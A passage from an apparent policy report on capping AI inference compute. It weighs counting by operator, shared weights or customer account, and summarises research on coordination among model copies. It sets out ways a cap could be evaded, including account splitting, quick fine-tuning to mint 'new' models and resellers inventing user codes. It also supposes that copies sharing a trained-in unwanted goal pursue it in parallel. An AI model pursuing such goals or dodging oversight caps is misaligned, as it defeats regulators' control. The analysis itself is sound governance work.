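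According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), another law firm's summary, officials add up the TPP at a single data centre or across "linked data centers", meaning sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This addresses one evasion open under Aguirre's shortcut of measuring each cluster, where an operator could divide a service among three sites. But the data centres themselves must be linked, so a company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected hosts would stay below the threshold at each, although it controlled 7,000 in all.

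It is less clear whether several Chinese customers of one data centre share a total. The bureau's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in others. The law firms' summaries differ in the same way, with Wiley Rein using the singular and Morrison Foerster the plural. If ten unrelated firms each rent 200 H100s in the same building, each is far below the threshold, but their total is well above it. An inference cap with the same ambiguity would invite the same dispute on a larger scale.

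The duties fall mainly on suppliers of computing power. Anyone who exports or transfers the chips knowing that a data centre will use them this way needs a licence. If a data centre begins to serve Chinese companies later, the duty passes to its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer. Data centres that already served them above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence, and all of them must look into who owns and controls their customers.

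Under the rule, an exporter that ships chips to a US-headquartered company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs no licence but must tell the bureau who the parties and their ultimate parents are, where the chips are going, and what their TPP is. The bureau expects about 970 additional reports a year at a total cost of $16,720, according to 日本時事新聞, so counting chips by company costs exporters little.

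Computing for commercial recommender systems is also exempt from the licence, provided it is reported. The exemption covers systems that only rank, filter or recommend products and content based on users' past behaviour. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. A similar exemption would remove most of Meta's computing for advertising from its operator total.

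The rule also shows how companies respond to this kind of unit. On the day it took effect, Morrison Foerster advised firms with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. Such a separation can be honest compliance, but it can also lower the total counted for legal purposes without changing what any customer does.

### Internal use

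The best argument for counting by operator is that it includes work no customer pays for. Epoch AI reports that most of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 went to research and training, so a count based on customers' bills would have missed most of its activity. A laboratory's internal work includes running its own agents, which may use an unreleased model under staff who can change its instructions or remove its safeguards.

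The sample provider's research project in stream c has no customer, so the provider could leave it out of its billing records without falsifying an invoice. But the project uses 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which takes about 80,000 H100s at a quarter of peak speed, and the provider would have trouble hiding that many chips and their power supply. If the provider rents the chips, their owner also has a record of them.

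The hardware reading also has a limit. An inspector who sees only the load on the machines can tell that inference is happening but not whether the copies are working together, because eighty thousand chips serving one research project look much like eighty thousand serving several million chat sessions.

### What the total contains

Chat accounts for 69 per cent of the sample provider's 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the cooperating agents in streams c and d for 23 per cent, and the coding app for the rest.

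The provider has to cut 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s to get under the cap, and it can choose where. Turning away 5 million of its 15 million chat users would be enough, and all 1.2 million agents in streams c and d could keep running as before. If it closed the chat service instead, it could expand its research project to 4 million agents, four times the present number, and still comply. An operator that sells nothing and devotes every chip to one internal project can run the largest such project under the cap.

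Counting by operator can also undercount, when a project uses more than one operator. Suppose a group of agents needs 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and rents half of that from each of two companies. The group is 50 per cent over the cap, but each operator supplies only 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so neither has broken the law. A test of common control would not help, because the two operators are independent and share only a customer.

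| Question | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common goal, exchange of information, division of labour, joint results | Fair on each | Nine in ten of the sample provider's copies are chat sessions that show none of the signs, but most groups of agents run with one operator |
| Existing records | Good | Operators keep chip inventories, rental contracts and power bills |
| Privacy | Good | Officials read no text and need no customer names |
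| Stability | Good | Companies and their fleets last for months or years |
| Cost of splitting | Fair | An operator would have to hand hardware to an independent owner, but a customer needs only a second supplier |
| Harmless users | Poor | Chat users supply 69 per cent of the sample total |

### Whether size is a reason to regulate

There is still a reasonable case for regulating whole companies. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that laws on the most advanced AI have focused on a few large developers because they can best bear the cost, which spares ordinary users and smaller firms. Unlike a swarm of agents, a company also has an address, officers and assets, so a regulator can inspect it, give it orders and fine it.

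The strongest reason to count by operator under an inference cap is that a company can quickly put its chips to another use. By loading different software, the sample provider could use the hardware behind its chat service to run 4.5 million fast agents on a single project instead. On this view, the operator's total measures what the company could do at short notice. A regulator may not learn of the switch in time, so it makes sense to limit the total in advance.

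The reply is that a service's size does not make it a single agent. A firm can be an agent in List's sense without its customers' chat sessions being part of that agent. Fifteen million people asking about recipes and tax forms are not pursuing the firm's goals. An official who counts all their sessions as one system will find the largest services, which may or may not be where the most capable groups of agents are.

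Raising the limit for whole companies doesn't resolve the disagreement. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, the sample provider could keep all its chat users and also expand its research project from 1 million agents to about 44 million, nearly nine times as many as would fit under the original cap. A limit high enough for a popular service is too high for a single group of agents, and both count toward the same total.

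Caputo's argument also depends on there being only a few leading developers. He warns that if progress comes less from enormous training runs and more from methods such as reasoning at inference time, many more companies may produce frontier models, and authorities will no longer be able to rely on a short list of names. Operator totals can still shorten the list, because a company whose total inference is below the cap can't be running a system above it on its own machines. Officials therefore need to inspect only the few fleets large enough to exceed the cap, and customers who buy from several operators at once.

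## Counting by shared model weights

A regulator who counts by shared weights adds up the inference compute used by every copy that runs on the same file of learned numbers, regardless of who uses it or why. The total can include several companies' machines. It can also leave out part of a company's traffic, since most large operators run more than one model.

### The argument from shared dispositions

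Training shapes a model's habits as well as its knowledge, including which requests it refuses, how it chooses between equally good options, and how much it trusts unfamiliar users. The weights store all of this, so every copy starts with it. If a certain phrase can override one copy's safeguards, the same phrase will probably work on the others. If training has left the model with an unwanted goal, every copy has that goal, and millions of them could pursue it in parallel. An inspector might see them all working toward it, yet find no messages between them and no coordinating agent.

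On this view, the inference FLOP/s used to run one set of weights measures how fast a single training mistake can do damage. Drexler also lists similarity among the conditions that favour collusion. But the argument depends on the factual claim that copies make similar choices even when nothing connects them.

### Experiments on copies that cannot communicate

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 language models to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. Under one set of instructions, participants only had to give a valid answer. Under another, they were promised a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and under a third, for giving a different answer. Each model answered each question 50 times under each set of instructions, and no run had access to any other.

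The researchers scored the results by agreement rate, the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same:

A = Σᵣ (mᵣ / N) × (mᵣ − 1) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of runs and mᵣ is the number of runs in which the answer was r. If the answer is Paris in 40 of 50 runs and Tokyo in the other 10, the agreement rate is 67 per cent.

| Instructions | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
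|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Two copies with no reason to match agreed more often than two people who were trying to match. The copies also adjusted to the reward, answering 1 about 6 per cent of the time when any number would do and 79 per cent of the time when they had to match. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy of itself changed the agreement rates by only about two percentage points.

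When rewarded for differing, copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B still agreed 93 per cent of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11 per cent of the time. Operators can reduce agreement between copies without changing the weights. It fell to 12 per cent when the researchers told models to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random.

People do better relative to models when the obvious answer depends on local culture. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) used an older experiment in which around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham chose from short lists of options, with 14 questions for each city. They gave the same questions to more than 20 models and ran each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. Their score is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random choice scores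 about 1 and unanimity scores 5.

| City and instructions | People | Meta's Llama models | Alibaba's Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick any option | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match your partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick any option | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match your partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

These scores pool two or three large models from one developer, so they measure how alike related models are, not how alike exact copies are. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three developers, people clearly did better than the models in Nottingham. Aharon and colleagues write that people also did better there than any single family of models, but in their own table Llama did better than people on average.

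The models' mistakes also had a pattern. When asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most people chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose whichever option came first in the shuffled list.

Both experiments used trivial questions, and neither shows that copies would agree on a plan that takes many steps. Affonso (2026) comes closer to testing dispositions that matter in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models and 38 classic games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better when neither betrays than when both do. The share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude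 Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth and last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. If a thousand firms used that model to negotiate, their agents might all betray their partners at the same point without having agreed to.

Affonso's results also show that models with different weights can share a disposition, and that an update can remove it. Four of Anthropic's larger models, each with its own weights, came within 2.5 percentage points of one another. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent to 1.5 per cent over successive versions.

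### Similar choice is not joint action

Similarity alone provides none of the four signs of collective agency. For example, fifteen million chat sessions can recommend the same recipe without any of them helping another.

Copies need a channel before they can act jointly, and some models make little use of one. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports how often agents coordinated when they shared a store of information but were not told to work together. Agents on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in all 50 test worlds, agents on Claude Sonnet 5 in 2 of 50, and agents on Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100. The test was designed so that agents could not coordinate without the store. The rate also varied between runs of the same model. GPT-5.4 mini coordinated in 26 of 49 worlds in the original set-up and in 7 of 28 in a replication.

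Similarity can even make it harder for copies to divide up work. Suppose a thousand copies must each choose which part of a program to search for flaws, with nobody assigning the parts. The copies that Ballestero and colleagues tested gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time when they stood to gain by differing, so many of the thousand would probably search the same part. Copies can avoid this by exchanging messages, using a coordinating agent or choosing at random, and a regulator could look for any of these methods directly.

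AI agents that make similar choices can do harm without acting together or aiming at a worse result. Ballestero and colleagues give an example in which two firms use AI to screen the same applicants. If both systems rely on the same documents, 69 per cent of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 73 per cent if they rely on different ones. A government may well want to limit how many decisions depend on one model, but an inference cap is a poor way to do so because screening takes little compute. At 1,000 tokens per application, a model with 100 billion active parameters could screen a million applicants with 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or two seconds of computing at the cap.

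The remaining argument is that copies of one model could turn into a group more readily than the same number of unrelated systems. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) found that coordination rose with the number of copies and was weaker in groups that mixed models. This is a reason to watch very large populations of one model, but a weaker reason to treat them as one system already, because most copies serve separate users and never exchange anything.

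### What counts as the same weights

A rule about identical weights needs a test of whether weights are identical. The simplest test is to compare hashes, which are short codes that software computes from files. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so matching hashes are strong evidence that two files are the same. A mismatch is only weak evidence that the models are different, because operators alter the files for routine reasons.

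California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with model variants by listing them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) sets out the bill's four kinds of "covered model derivative": an unmodified copy, a copy modified without fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data), a copy with a limited amount of fine-tuning, and a copy combined with other software. An inference cap could use a similar list, with a record for each entry.

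| Variant | What happens to the weights | Record that settles the case | Count with the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Nothing | Hash of the file that each server loads | Yes |
| Compressed copy | Rounding changes nearly every number | Conversion log with the hashes of both files | Yes |
| Add-on adapter | The original stays intact, and a small file of extra weights adjusts its output | Serving log that names the original and the adapter for each request | Yes |
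| Fine-tuned version | Further training shifts some or all of them | Training log with the parent's hash and the FLOP spent | Yes, with one exception for outsiders |
| Expanded model | The developer adds new weights to the trained ones and continues training | The same training log | As for fine-tuning |
| Distilled model | A new network learns from the original's output and takes over none of its weights | List of training data that names the model behind each part | No |
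| System that mixes models | Each model keeps its own | Call log that names the model behind each step | Each model separately |

Compressed copies are the easiest altered variants to classify. Operators round the weights to save memory, and the result usually behaves much like the original. An inspector who doubts the log can repeat the conversion and compare the files.

Because of adapters, a rule cannot require the weights to be exactly identical. One server can hold a single large model and switch between many customers' adapters from one request to the next. If each adapter created a new unit, an operator could give every customer an adapter that changes almost nothing and never reach the cap. Nearly all the arithmetic still uses the original weights, so the FLOP/s should count toward the original model's total.

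Distilled models are harder to count this way because they don't share their teacher's weights. Pistillo and Villalobos report that a distilled model can be about ten times smaller than its teacher. The same FLOP/s can run ten times as many copies of a model with a tenth of the active parameters, so 50 million fast agents would fit under the cap instead of 5 million. For training thresholds, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating a distilled model whenever its teacher is over the threshold. A cap could likewise add the distilled model's compute to its teacher's total. Officials would then no longer be counting by shared weights, and they would have to decide how much of a model's training text must come from another model before the two count as one system.

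Counting by shared weights has no good way to handle systems that mix models. Many services, for example, send easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one. If the rule merged any two models that work on the same job, the sample provider's research project would join M and N, and the total would be 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the same as for the whole operator. Keeping the models separate would split the compute for a single job between two systems.

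### How much fine-tuning makes a new model

Several proposals already say how much fine-tuning matters, but for training thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning toward the threshold once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They start from a published scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its training compute. Measured error varies by about 1 per cent, so they look for a drop of 2 per cent, which is large enough to be a real improvement. Under the scaling law that takes 14.4 per cent more compute:

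0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The threshold was set high so that regulators could ignore routine work. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as pre-training. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama.

The European Union sets a higher threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The underlying test is a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which officials judge case by case and generally presume above one third, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the company does not know the original compute and cannot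 estimate it, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the law firm Freshfields. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

Under an inference cap, an operator wants each version of a model to count as new, because each new model brings another allowance of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The EU rule creates the opposite incentive, because a company that fine-tunes a model takes on duties if the result counts as new. The table shows how much training compute an operator would need to gain another allowance if a cap used each of the lines above to separate a version from its parent, assuming the parent took 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

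| Line | Fine-tuning needed | Time for a fleet that performs 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (Pistillo and Villalobos) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 42 hours |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (SB 1047) | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 83 hours |
| One third (EU) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 93 hours |

A company big enough to worry about the cap could cross even the highest threshold in four days. A percentage threshold therefore won't stop the largest operators from splitting a model.

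The EU's one-third test applies only to outsiders, and its rule for a model's original provider is more useful here. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, whatever the provider develops from its large pre-training run (the first main phase of training), including by fine-tuning, is "never a new model". A cap could adopt this as a family rule, under which everything a developer makes from one pre-training run shares one total. The one-third test could still apply to outsiders who are independent of the developer.

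The argument from shared dispositions only partly supports the family rule, because two members of a family can behave quite differently. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that sharply improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute, and Affonso cites research in which fine-tuning on a narrow task caused misbehaviour in unrelated areas. A rule based on behaviour would require testing every version, and operators could make new versions faster than officials could test them.

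### The sample provider's totals

Counting by weights gives the sample provider two totals. Models M and N come from separate pre-training runs in this example.

| Stream | Model M, FLOP/s | Model N, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| a. Public chat service | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 0 |
| b. Coding app | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 0 |
| c. Research project | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| d. Outside project | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 0 |
| Total | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 × 10¹⁹ |

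Model M is 20 per cent over the cap, and model N is at a tenth of it. Chat makes up 75 per cent of M's total, compared with 69 per cent of the operator's total, because half of the research project is counted under model N.

Counting by shared weights splits the research project into two systems of 500,000 agents each. The provider could add 4.5 million agents on model N before N reached the cap. If it closed its other services and ran the project at the limit on both models, it would have 10 million fast agents working on one project, twice what the cap is meant to allow. A third model would allow 5 million more.

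Using different models need not weaken such a project. Ballestero and colleagues measured a drop in agreement between different models when they made choices without communicating, but the agents in this project receive their assignments from a coordinating agent. A second model may even catch the first one's mistakes.

To bring M within the cap, the provider could move the coding app and the rest of the research project to N. M would then be exactly at 10²⁰ FLOP/s and N at 3 × 10¹⁹, and nobody would have to stop work. Spreading traffic over models that really differ means that a flaw in one affects fewer users. Without the family rule, though, the provider could also comply by fine-tuning M for an afternoon and calling the result a new model, which would share nearly all of M's flaws.

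### When one company hosts every copy

Counting by shared weights is easy to administer while a developer keeps its weights secret and runs every copy itself. Operators' billing logs usually name the model behind each request because prices differ by model, and the serving software must identify which file to load. Officials would follow a handful of model families and read only token counts and hashes. To check the model names in the logs, an inspector could send test questions to the service and compare its answers with those the registered model gives.

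Counting by shared weights is harder when more than one company hosts the model. In the earlier example, cloud company C runs model M for its own customers at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which raises M's total to 1.5 × 10²⁰. Adding the hosts' compute together prevents a customer from staying under the cap by renting the same model from two companies, which counting by operator allows. But neither host can see or slow the other's traffic. If the provider cut its own use of M to 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the model would be exactly at the cap, and any growth at C would put it over again. The law would therefore have to give each host a share of the model's allowance.

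Publishing the weights removes the advantage altogether, because anyone with enough chips can then run copies that no company or official can count.

| Question | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common goal, exchange of information, division of labour, joint results | Poor on each | More than nine in ten copies of model M are chat sessions, and the largest cooperating group is split between two models |
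| Existing records | Good | Hosts already log which model serves each request; published weights have no such record |
| Privacy | Good | Token counts and hashes are enough |
| Stability | Good | A model family lasts for months or longer, even if its versions change often |
| Cost of splitting | Poor | A small change creates a new file, and under a family rule an operator can still spread one project over several models |
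| Harmless users | Poor | Chat users supply 75 per cent of model M's total |

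## Counting by customer account

A regulator that counts by customer account adds up the inference run under each account and compares each total with the cap. The account is the easiest unit to start with because companies that sell access to models already meter every account and refuse its requests once it passes a limit.

### Limits that providers already enforce

Most business customers connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company limits how many requests, input tokens and output tokens each organisation using its API can use per minute on each model. An organisation can set lower limits for its own workspaces, for example one per team. Organisations move up through three standard tiers, Start, Build and Scale, as they build a history of use.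 New customers may begin below all three, which Anthropic describes as a precaution against fraud.

OpenAI also sets its limits for organisations and the projects inside them, not for individual users. It automatically moves a customer to a higher tier once the customer has bought enough credit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the limits for the model of that name.

The table converts four of these limits into FLOP/s. It assumes that every model uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, as the sample provider's models do, and that reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one.

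| Provider and tier | Model | Tokens per minute | Tokens per second | FLOP/s | Accounts at the limit needed to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.4 million | 40,000 | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 12,500 |
| Anthropic, Scale | Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 million | 200,000 | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 2,500 |
| OpenAI, Build | GPT-6 Astra | 1 million | 16,700 | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 30,000 |
| OpenAI, Grow | GPT-6 Astra | 40 million | 667,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 750 |

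A customer on a standard tier is therefore far below the cap. Anthropic's limits apply separately to each model or group of older models, so a Scale customer could use all of them at once. If each model used 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the customer would reach about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, roughly a third of the proposed reporting level of 10¹⁸. Anthropic tells customers who want higher limits to contact its sales staff. A customer large enough to interest a regulator has probably negotiated terms with a person, and the provider will know a good deal about who that customer is.

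A regulator would not need to build much to read these figures. Anthropic already lets a customer's software look up the customer's organisation and workspace limits and change the workspace limits. The regulator would need similar access to data on actual use, since a limit only sets the most an account may consume.

### Different meters for the same tokens

The providers designed their meters to share out capacity and prevent abuse, and they count differently. Anthropic's input limit leaves out most cached tokens, which are text the model has already read and for which the provider has stored the intermediate results. In the company's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute can process 10 million if 80 per cent of them come from the cache. This omission is roughly right for an inference cap, because the provider skips most of the arithmetic for a cached token.

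OpenAI counts each request as either an estimate based on its length or the longest reply the customer allows, whichever is larger. A short question that allows a 4,000-token reply counts as 4,000 tokens even if the answer takes 50. Failed requests also count. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also sells OpenAI's model. On one of AWS's two-way connections to the model, each output token uses ten tokens of the customer's quota, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. A customer that sends 500,000 tokens and receives 500,000 would use 5.5 million tokens of that quota for a million tokens of work.

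The per-minute limits don't cover batch jobs, which OpenAI runs when it has spare capacity. A customer on its highest standard tier can queue 15 billion input tokens of batch jobs for GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI processed a full queue in one day, that customer's total would rise by about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

A statute should therefore start from the tokens that providers bill, including those from batch jobs, and set its own conversion to FLOP. It must also set the period over which officials average the rate. One minute would match the providers' existing limits, although Anthropic may enforce its limits over shorter intervals.

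One customer can also have several accounts for ordinary commercial reasons. For example, customers can buy Anthropic's models through AWS as well as directly from Anthropic. On AWS, the starting limits apply to each workspace instead of each organisation, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*. A firm that buys the same model directly and through a cloud company has at least two usage totals, and no single invoice shows both.

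### How ready the controls are

In September 2026, Ansari rated twenty ways of governing inference on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Rate limiting and account identity with request tracing both received the top rating. All four providers in the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS) offer both commercially.

The top rating means that a major provider already runs the underlying technology, not that the control would withstand someone trying to get around it. Ansari uses "account identity" to mean a login that the provider can trace to a customer, "not full regulatory KYC" ("know your customer", the checks banks make to verify their clients' identities).

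Ansari then tested each control against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles: developer, deployer, user and someone who retrains the model. Six of the twelve do not apply to account identity or rate limiting. Against the other six, account identity is adequate in two cases, partly effective in two and inadequate in two, while rate limiting is adequate in two and partly effective in four. Of the twenty controls, thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. The main weakness of counting by account is that a user can spread requests over many identities, which Ansari includes in the list of threats.

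### One account with many people behind it

The table divides the sample provider's traffic by account. It assumes that each chat session belongs to a different account.

| Stream | Accounts | Copies per account | FLOP/s per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| a. Public chat service | 15 million | 1 | 6 × 10¹² |
| b. Coding app | 1 | 500,000 | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| c. The provider's research project | None | – | Not counted |
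| d. Outside project | 20,000 | 10 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |

Counting by account avoids the problem that chat users cause when compute is counted by operator or by shared weights. Each user's tiny total is counted separately, so users can't push one another over the cap, however many there are. This method also leaves out the research project, because internal work needs no account.

The coding app now looks like by far the largest AI system in the provider's records. Its total is 20,000 times that of any account in stream d, and it is the only account above the reporting level. But its half-million developers are writing unrelated programs, and each developer uses about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If the app grew to more than 5 million developers, it would exceed the cap even if no two of them were working together.

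The same thing happens with a reseller, a company that buys access in bulk and sells it on under its own name. The provider sees one customer with heavy and varied traffic. The reseller knows how many users it has and what each consumes, because it has to bill them.

A rule could require apps and resellers to pass on this breakdown. They could attach to each request a code that stands for the user without naming them, and the provider could total the tokens for each code. The coding app would then appear as 500,000 small users. OpenAI already advises customers that offer its models to others to consider limits on individual users, so many of these customers will have suitable records. But a dishonest reseller could invent codes to make one large user look like thousands of small ones, and the provider would have trouble noticing.

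### One project with many accounts

In stream d, each account runs ten agents at 250 tokens per second each, or 150,000 tokens per minute in total. That fits within the lowest standard tier at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic allows a Start customer 400,000 output tokens per minute on Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI allows a Build customer a million tokens per minute on GPT-6 Astra. The project can also grow by adding accounts of the same size. With 300,000 accounts it would use 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, 50% more than the cap allows, while each account would still use only 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

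Operators have already dealt with account networks of this size. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using its Claude models' output to train their own. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. None of the three had responded publicly when the trade publication TechInformed reported the accusations.

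A service that resold access ran one network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, about as many as stream d. The network mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the campaign harder to detect. Counting by account fails here both because one developer's work was spread over many accounts and because the network also carried other people's requests.

In a joint warning in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese companies of model distillation involving billions of tokens since late 2024. Anthropic has separately attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

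These campaigns would not have come near an inference cap. At 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, a billion tokens take two seconds of computing at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But the campaigns show that an organisation with a strong enough motive can run tens of thousands of accounts, and a cap counted by account would give large users another motive to do so.

Money would limit a project like stream d more than rate limits would. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so each account in stream d would cost $7.50 a minute and the whole project $150,000 a minute. Anthropic's Start tier has a monthly spending limit of $500, and an account spending at that rate would reach it in 67 minutes. A cheaper model would lower the bill, but someone would still have to make payments that leave records.

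### Which signs connect accounts

Anthropic traced the campaigns through features the accounts shared. In the campaign it attributed to DeepSeek, accounts had the same traffic patterns, used the same payment methods and coordinated their timing. In other campaigns, the company compared network addresses and request metadata, the technical data sent with a request. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

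Another sign is that the accounts react together. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Thousands of independent customers might also try a new model, but they would be unlikely to move so much of their traffic so quickly.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that go straight to their maximum, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large company. An operator can check all three from usage counts. Existing limits on sudden growth help less. OpenAI advises customers above a million input tokens per minute to grow by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes, but a customer following this advice could still go from 1 million to 40 million in about two and a half hours. The advice never applies to accounts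 as small as those in stream d.

The content of requests provides some of the best evidence that accounts share a purpose. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt is unremarkable by itself, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, make the common purpose clear. However, software or staff have to process what customers wrote to find that pattern.

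No single provider can see all of a customer's usage when the customer buys from several. The three agencies report that the companies spread their work over several providers and cloud platforms to avoid detection at any one of them, and the agencies recommend that US companies compare activity with one another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company shared information about the operations it disrupted with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. A cap would require providers to exchange such information routinely, at least about customers that buy from more than one of them.

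### Identity checks

Proposals to identify cloud customers are older than these campaigns. Ansari cites Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who argued that the US government should require cloud companies to run know-your-customer checks for advanced AI development. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a wider role for cloud companies, in which they would keep records, verify who their customers are and cut off those that break the rules. The paper compares this role to the duties of airlines, which check passengers' identities, and banks, which must watch for money laundering.

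Executive Order 14110, now revoked, directed cloud companies to set up identification programmes for foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this record-keeping to domestic customers whose computing reached frontier levels. They argued that cloud companies can use billing information and basic technical data, most of which they already have, to tell how much computing a customer uses and whether it is for training or inference.

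Their proposal covers companies that rent out hardware. It leaves out services that sell access to a finished model, although they add that the same methods could help if governments wanted to regulate those services. The proposal therefore doesn't cover any of the accounts in streams a, b and d, which all buy tokens and rent no chips. It is also aimed at a small number of customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Ansari points out that identity checks on inference would have to handle large numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software.

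It is therefore difficult to choose the account size at which checks begin. Suppose the law required proof of identity from any customer above 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of the reporting level. Each account in stream d would be at a twentieth of that threshold. To include them, the threshold would have to fall to 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ten agents at 250 tokens per second are enough to reach that level, so many small software firms would have to prove their identity too.

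If the checks worked, they would reveal common ownership, and the provider could add up the 20,000 accounts and find that one customer was using 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The US export rule on remote access already takes account of the customer's ultimate parent, as Morrison Foerster explain. But the checks would find nothing if 20,000 real people had each opened an account and agreed to work on the same project. They would also stop at the reseller unless the law required the reseller to check its own users.

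### The cost in privacy and error

Account linking can mistakenly group unrelated customers because they also have things in common. Students at one university share network addresses, thousands of businesses schedule their software to run at midnight, and customers using the same popular template can send nearly identical requests.

When nearly all accounts are innocent, even a small error rate affects many people. Suppose the sample provider's software finds 90 per cent of the accounts in stream d and wrongly links 0.1 per cent of the 15 million chat accounts to them (both rates are invented). It flags 18,000 accounts correctly and 15,000 by mistake, so 45 per cent of the flagged accounts are innocent. Those 15,000 chat accounts add only about 1 per cent to the group's FLOP/s. Officials could therefore use the software to establish that a large group exists, but not to justify cutting off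 any particular account. Customers would need notice and a way to appeal, and any decision to throttle a linked group would need a human audit first.

How much privacy customers lose depends on which signs the provider uses. Token counts reveal little, but payment details and network addresses can identify a person, and prompts may contain medical or legal secrets. According to Ansari, Anthropic already collects identity documents and biometric data in certain circumstances. Ansari considers monitoring the compute and content of individual requests closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and thinks the extent to which European and American privacy law allow it is unsettled.

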